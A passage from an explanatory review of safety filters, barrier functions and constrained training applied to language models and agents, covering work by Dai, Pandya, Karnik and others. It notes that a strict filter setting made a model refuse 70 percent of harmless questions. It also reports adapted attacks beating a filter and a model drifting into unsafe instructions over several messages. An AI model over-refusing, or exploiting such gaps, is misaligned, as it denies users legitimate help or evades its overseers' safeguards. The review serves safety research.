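The first column overstates the filter's effectiveness, because the filter's training data came from the same nine attacks, though with different harmful requests. The adapted attack still succeeded often on three of the four models. Most scores for general ability hardly changed, but Qwen's score on school mathematics fell from 25 to 13 percent. A stronger filter setting reduced the adapted attack's success on Qwen to 1.3 percent, but the model then refused 70 percent of harmless questions in one test, compared with 28 percent without the filter.

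Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, use the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues to learn a safety value that predicts whether a response will become offensive. Their language model always picks the most likely token, so each hidden state leads to a single continuation. They report that, on five open models, their method gave earlier and more accurate warnings than two rival methods. However, they define failure as text that a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets labels offensive, so the method might miss politely worded instructions for making a poison.

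### Steering an agent instead of refusing

An AI agent is a language model that also acts, for example by buying goods or driving a car. Guardrails for agents usually block an action that looks unsafe, but if a guardrail blocks a car from steering, the car may hit an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a guardrail that substitutes a safe action. It defines failure by outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget, rather than by the wording of the agent's output.

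The guardrail is a small language model that reads a description of the situation. It learned safety values in a simulator, again with the discounted equation. When it steered a simulated car by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77 percent of runs. A version given the exact position did so in 85 percent, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best general model without special training, did so in 40 percent. Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail that stopped the simulation when it detected danger. With this guardrail, the car crashed less often but reached its goal no more often than without one.

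Their own guardrail overestimated how often it could recover. It had flagged as unsafe only 56 percent of the actions from which its recovery then failed.

In a shopping test, the guardrail had to bring a basket below $50 by removing at most five items. It succeeded with seven of eight starting baskets, as did GPT-4o, while the small model it was based on succeeded with five. In a third test, it advised a simulated driver who listened only to urgent warnings. The driver arrived safely 53 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent with advice from the untrained model, but the researchers had supplied the correct steering action, so the guardrail only had to phrase it persuasively. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they acknowledge that many uses of agents lack a reliable simulator.

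These methods transfer much more easily when a language model commands a robot. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes how an ordinary barrier filter can correct the commands before the robot carries them out. The filter uses the robot's state and dynamics, so it does not matter that a language model proposed the action.

The proposals for text and agents fill the three roles like this:

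| Proposal | State | Dynamics | Safe set | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human-AI Safety* | internal view of the conversation | the network's updates, with the worst plausible human replies | harm still avoidable | no working filter |
| Singh and colleagues | token representations | equations for an idealised network | toxicity below its limit by a margin | a small transformer |
| Tran and colleagues | hidden state | the state moves as pushed | classifier accepts the state | four open models |
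| Karnik and Bansal | hidden state | the likeliest token each time | no offensive continuation | five open models |
| Pandya and colleagues | encoded text history | a simulator | failure still avoidable | simulated driving, shopping and advice |

### What does not carry over

A limit on the average cost is weaker in Safe RLHF than in Safety Gym, because harmless responses have negative costs and can offset harmful ones. A model meets the limit of −3 if nine responses in ten have a cost of −5 and the tenth has a cost of +15. The average also depends on the prompts used in training, while a malicious user will choose the worst prompts available. Stricter constraints, such as percentile criteria, limit the worst outcomes. Dai and colleagues take their objective from a 2017 paper on these criteria by Yinlam Chow and others, but constrain only the average.

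The learned cost is also often wrong. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 86 percent of responses as safe or harmful. The raters agreed on safety only about two thirds of the time. Training makes such errors more serious because it rewards the language model for helpful but harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe. New attacks and ratings in each round correct some of these errors. The final figure of 2.5 percent came from human judgments, so it does not depend on the cost model.

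Conversations have no equivalent of the car's braking equation. Safe RLHF covers only single exchanges, and a model that is safe in one exchange may not be safe over several. In an example from *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a model responded safely to a harmful request made in one message, but drifted from neutral advice to unsafe instructions when the user spread the same request over four messages. *Human-AI Safety* suggests using language models to simulate how people respond, but a guarantee would then hold only for people who behave within the simulated range.

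A car's filter can also work without information about the learner, because it can calculate what each action will do. A text filter may not be able to. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They conclude that filters without access to a model's internals cannot ensure safety. Their proof shows only that such models exist, and it doesn't rule out filters that read hidden states.

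### Do constraints only move the problem?

Critics say that a designer can misstate a cost as easily as a reward. Ray and colleagues replied partly by conjecturing that separating what a system should do from what it must not do makes safety requirements easier to learn and reuse.

Language models provide some early evidence for this. When Dai and colleagues had raters judge helpfulness and safety separately, the raters agreed 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent for a single combined rating. Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm. On average, a single barrier reduced harmful responses across all 14 kinds from 23 to 5 percent, so a barrier trained on one kind of harm also reduced others.

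Both results support the conjecture, but they do not resolve the critics' concerns. People still had to write each list of 14 harms, and a cost model may assign no cost to a harm missing from its list.

### Which traditions does this work cite?

Dai and colleagues cite Altman's book on CMDPs and a standard textbook on MDPs, but nothing on safety filters. Pandya and colleagues cite 93 works, including Rufus Isaacs's book on differential games and papers by Tomlin, Ames, Fisac, and Wabersich and Zeilinger, but neither Altman nor Safe RLHF. So constrained training and safety filters reached language models largely by separate routes, although *Human-AI Safety* and *BarrierSteer* cite both Safe RLHF and control theory. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Pandya and colleagues cite any work on communication networks.
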